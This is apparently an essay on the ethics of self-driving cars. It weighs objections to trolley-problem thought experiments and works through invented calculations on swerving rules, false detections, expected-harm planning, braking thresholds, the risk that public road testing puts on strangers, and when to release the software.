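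Vehicle dynamics partly support his doubt. Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that if every available path ends in a collision and no other vehicle is involved, the least risky action is always to brake in a straight line. In such a case the obstacle is closer than the car's stopping distance, so avoiding it takes a sharp turn. Tyres have limited grip to share between braking and turning, so a sharp turn may make the car lose its grip on the road.

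Goodall, however, writes that braking and swerving together often work better than braking alone at motorway speeds. By a rough calculation, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 56 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If it instead swerves, accelerating sideways at 5 metres per second squared, it moves two metres to the side in 0.9 seconds, after travelling only 27 metres. At 10 metres per second, braking works better, because the car can stop in about 6 metres but needs 9 to move aside.

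Swerving can therefore be the better choice on a fast road with an empty lane alongside. Davnall's argument is about cases where the car would also hit something if it swerved, as in trolley cases.

### Replies in defence of the trolley case

These questions will not disappear as technology improves because, as Goodall argues, even perfect cars would still crash. He imagines an automated car waiting at a red light, surrounded by other vehicles, as a distracted lorry driver approaches from behind. Even with flawless sensors and instant reactions, the car could not avoid some kind of collision. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, and no car can be sure of avoiding such states among unpredictable people and animals.

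The argument succeeds, but it doesn't establish everything that defenders of trolley cases need. The boxed-in car will certainly crash, but it can do almost nothing to affect who gets hurt. In Goodall's other example, a bus swerves into the car's lane on a bridge. The car does have a choice there, but Goodall stresses that it can only estimate the outcomes.

Keeling grants, for the sake of argument, that trolley cases will never happen on real roads, but replies that they can still show which considerations matter, just as the ideal gas law is useful although no real gas is ideal. He answers the objection about risk by saying that a decision under uncertainty depends on both the probability of each outcome and how good or bad it is. Trolley cases help only with judging how good or bad outcomes are, but nobody can calculate an expected value without that judgment.

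Davnall doubts that the two ingredients can be separated neatly, and borrows an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. A city that builds a stadium accepts a small risk that a worker will die. The moral question it decides is how much to spend on safety equipment, not whether sport is worth a life, and that question exists only because the outcome is uncertain.

Cases with certain outcomes also can't show how much people care about whether risk is shared fairly. Exposing 100 people to a 1 per cent risk of death each causes one expected death, the same number as killing one chosen person. Many people would accept the first for a good enough reason but refuse the second.

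In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends give a simpler reply to the objection about risk. They point out that thought experiments can include probabilities, such as a switch with only an 80 per cent chance of diverting the trolley. But they then raise their own objection, which is harder to answer.

In one thought experiment, two programmers are choosing training data for a self-driving car, and both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to include many unavoidable crashes so that the car will respond to them correctly. The other fears that this would make the car slightly worse at ordinary driving and lead to more crashes. If the second programmer is right, the car that saves the most lives overall might drive into five people instead of one in some very rare situation. The programmers would have followed the lesson of the trolley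 case, that saving more lives is better, by building a car that gives the "wrong" answer in the trolley case itself.

### Which objections succeed

Some philosophers have designed algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions. Keeling concedes that one objection to this use of trolley cases is decisive. The algorithms need facts that a car will not have, such as each person's chance of survival, and they consist of explicit rules, whereas much driving software learns from examples. Together with Basl and Behrends's argument about training, this objection defeats the idea of solving dilemmas one by one and programming the answers into cars.

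LaCroix's criticism shows that dilemmas cannot test whether software behaves ethically. A car that agreed with the Moral Machine's visitors 95 per cent of the time would match popular opinion about imaginary crashes. Its score would be no evidence that popular opinion is right, and little evidence of how the car drives.

The other objections limit the use of trolley cases but do not show that the method is unsound. Arguments from these cases can be sound even if Koopman is right that the cases have taken up too much attention, and Smith's experience suggests that they did for a while. Himmelreich and Davnall show that real dilemmas must be rare, but this does not matter when the cases are used only to test a moral principle. Uncertainty about outcomes does not prevent that use either, as Keeling says.

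Assuming certainty weakens surveys more than philosophical arguments, because people who would swerve to save five certain lives might not swerve to save five probable ones.

### A rule that swerves to save five

Awad and colleagues write that guidelines for dilemmas do not depend on how often dilemmas occur. That is true if the software never makes a mistake. If it sometimes detects people who are not there, the frequency of real dilemmas can determine whether a rule reduces or increases deaths.

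The rates in this example are invented. A fleet of automated cars drives 10 billion miles a year. Once in every billion miles, a car can avoid hitting five pedestrians only by swerving into one person at the roadside. The fleet therefore faces ten real dilemmas a year, and 50 people die if the cars stay on course. A rule to swerve would cut the deaths to ten.

If the perception software reports a group of five people who aren't there while somebody is standing at the roadside, the rule still makes the car swerve, killing that person without saving anyone.

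| Phantom groups a year | Swerves, each killing one person | Deaths if the cars never swerve | Share of swerves that save nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 0% |
| 10 (one per billion miles) | 20 | 50 | 50% |
| 40 (one per 250 million miles) | 50 | 50 | 80% |
| 100 (one per 100 million miles) | 110 | 50 | 91% |
| 1,000 (one per 10 million miles) | 1,010 | 50 | 99% |

If r is the number of real dilemmas and f the number of phantom ones, the rule prevents 5r deaths and causes r + f. It saves lives only if

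5r > r + f, or f < 4r

The rule saves lives only if there are fewer than 40 phantoms a year, or one per 250 million miles, which means that more than a fifth of the reported groups must be real. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that phantoms are this rare would take about 750 million miles without one, according to the formula for failure-free testing. That is six times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by September 2025.

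The threshold becomes stricter under more realistic assumptions. If the software misses half of the real groups, the rule can save only half as many lives, and it breaks even at 20 phantoms a year instead of 40. If hard braking would save three of the five pedestrians anyway, swerving saves a net one life per real dilemma instead of four, and the rule breaks even at ten. With both changes, it breaks even at five phantoms a year, or one every two billion miles.

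Engineers could let the car swerve only when the software is almost certain that the group is real. The car would then swerve for fewer phantom groups but ignore more real ones. Engineers would also need to know that the software is wrong once in a thousand times when it gives a certainty of 99.9 per cent, which is hard to check for a situation that arises ten times a year.

Emergency braking can tolerate far more false alarms, because a needless stop rarely kills anybody. A false-alarm share of 84 per cent, as in the earlier invented example, may be acceptable for braking, but it would make this swerving rule kill more people than it saves.

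The trolley case still matters to the calculation because some people think that killing an uninvolved bystander is worse than letting a pedestrian die. If they count it as twice as bad, two fifths of the reported groups must be real before the rule is justified, and the limit falls from 40 phantoms to 15. If they count it as five times as bad, the rule is never better than staying on course, even with perfect software. Philosophical argument can help to settle how to weigh the two deaths, and engineers can then measure whether the software is reliable enough for the rule.

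### Planning by expected harm

A car does not need a special rule for dilemmas if it compares the expected harm of every path it could take. Goodall gives a basic version of this method:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here X is a path, x is one of its possible outcomes, s(x) is the severity of that outcome, and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes that path. For each path, the software multiplies the severity of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the path with the lowest total.

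In Goodall's example of the bus on the bridge, the car can veer off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past in case the bus returns to its own lane. The severities and probabilities in the table are invented.

| Path | Possible outcomes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Veer off the bridge | Severe crash (10), certain | 10 |
| Hit the bus head-on | Moderate crash (5), certain | 5 |
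| Try to squeeze past | No crash if the bus moves back (10% chance), otherwise a severe crash (8) | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |

The car should hit the bus head-on. But if the bus had a 50 per cent chance of moving back, squeezing past would be the better choice, with an expected harm of 4. Squeezing past becomes better once that chance exceeds 37.5 per cent, so a modest error in predicting the bus's path could lead the car to choose the worse crash.

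Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest part morally. Setting severities means putting death, injury and property damage on one scale. Minimising total expected harm can also be unfair. If a car cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, this method selects the one wearing a helmet, because that rider is likely to suffer less, and it therefore penalises people for protecting themselves.

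Later planners were designed to correct for this. In 2023, Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues in Munich published a planner that estimates the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision times the likely harm. It then balances reducing the total risk against other principles, such as giving priority to whoever is worst off and limiting the risk any one person faces. They tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios.

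The method can handle uncertainty that the software has recognised. It gives some weight to a half-hidden shape with a 40 per cent chance of being a pedestrian, which a simple detection threshold might discard. But a pedestrian who is missing from the process model adds nothing to the expected harm of any path. Engineers can reduce this problem by programming the planner to allow for a possible pedestrian behind every parked van, but they then have to choose a probability, and a high one would make the car crawl down every street.

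### Weighing missed hazards against false alarms

Every automated car needs an answer to a more ordinary question, which is how sure it must be that something is in the way before it brakes hard. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, braking causes less expected harm when

p × (harm of a missed hazard) > (1 − p) × (harm of a needless stop)

If engineers judge missing a pedestrian to be 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability that a pedestrian is ahead exceeds about 0.1 per cent. If they judge it to be 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1 per cent. Uber made this kind of trade-off when it suppressed hard braking to avoid false alarms, although nobody there seems to have described it as an ethical decision.

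The two errors also endanger different people. A needless stop puts passengers and the drivers behind at risk, while failing to detect a pedestrian endangers someone who gets nothing from the journey. A company hears from passengers every day, but from pedestrians mostly after something has gone wrong, so it has a commercial reason to make the ride smoother by braking too rarely.

The braking-based measures of Kaul and colleagues (2026) and the simulations of Nascimento and colleagues (2026) make the comparison less speculative, but neither can determine how much discomfort or delay is worth accepting to prevent an injury.

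An average error rate may also hide who bears the risk. Koopman's team found that a widely used vision system failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests through long stretches of video, although a human viewer could see them easily. Road workers and police officers wear such vests because they have to stand near traffic. Dilemmas about choosing between two victims don't raise the question of whether it is fair to leave these workers at greater risk than everyone else.

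### Who bears the risk of testing

Engineers can find some faults only by testing on public roads, so other road users take part in the test whether they want to or not. Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to take part in testing Uber's software. William Widen, the law professor in the discussion with Koopman, describes the usual justification for this testing as "losses now, gains later" and says it looks a lot like using road users as guinea pigs.

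The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests asking of any risk whether the people exposed to it also benefit from it, have a say in it and know about it. Public tests of automated cars do badly on all three counts. Pedestrians on a test route might one day benefit from safer traffic, but the company expects to benefit much sooner, and most of the pedestrians don't know the route exists.

Testing self-driving cars in public can be acceptable despite the risk, since society also lets learner drivers onto the road. But learners have an instructor beside them and usually start on quiet streets. A company can limit the risk by testing at low speeds, as Uber did after the collision, or by putting a second person in the car. A company that skips these precautions saves money and time by exposing strangers to more risk.

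### When to release

Smith thinks the fundamental ethical question is how to balance caution and urgency when human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States alone. He would accept simple rules for emergencies, such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in the lane, if this brings useful automation sooner, even though the rules will sometimes give a poor result.

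Koopman wants a larger margin. He once said automated cars would need to be 10 to 100 times as safe as human drivers, partly because real roads are usually harder than tests, and partly because the public will see the people a car kills and not those it saves. He also wants companies to follow the industry's own safety standards before they release a car. In 2021 he said nobody knew when automated cars would become safer than people. Waymo's injury rates have since provided an answer for its cars in the cities where they drive, but the question remains open for other developers, and for Waymo with each major update.

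Widen found in 2021 that Aurora, which had bought Uber's self-driving division, did not state in a document for investors whether it would wait until its software was safer than a human driver or release the software earlier in the hope that it would improve. Outsiders can hold a company to a safety standard if it states a figure in advance.

An overall figure may still not be enough because, as Goodall points out, a fall in total deaths can hide a rise among one group. In an invented example, automated cars cut a city's annual road deaths from 100 to 80, while deaths among cyclists rise from five to ten. The city's cyclists are then twice as likely to be killed, and most of them will never have ridden in one of the cars.
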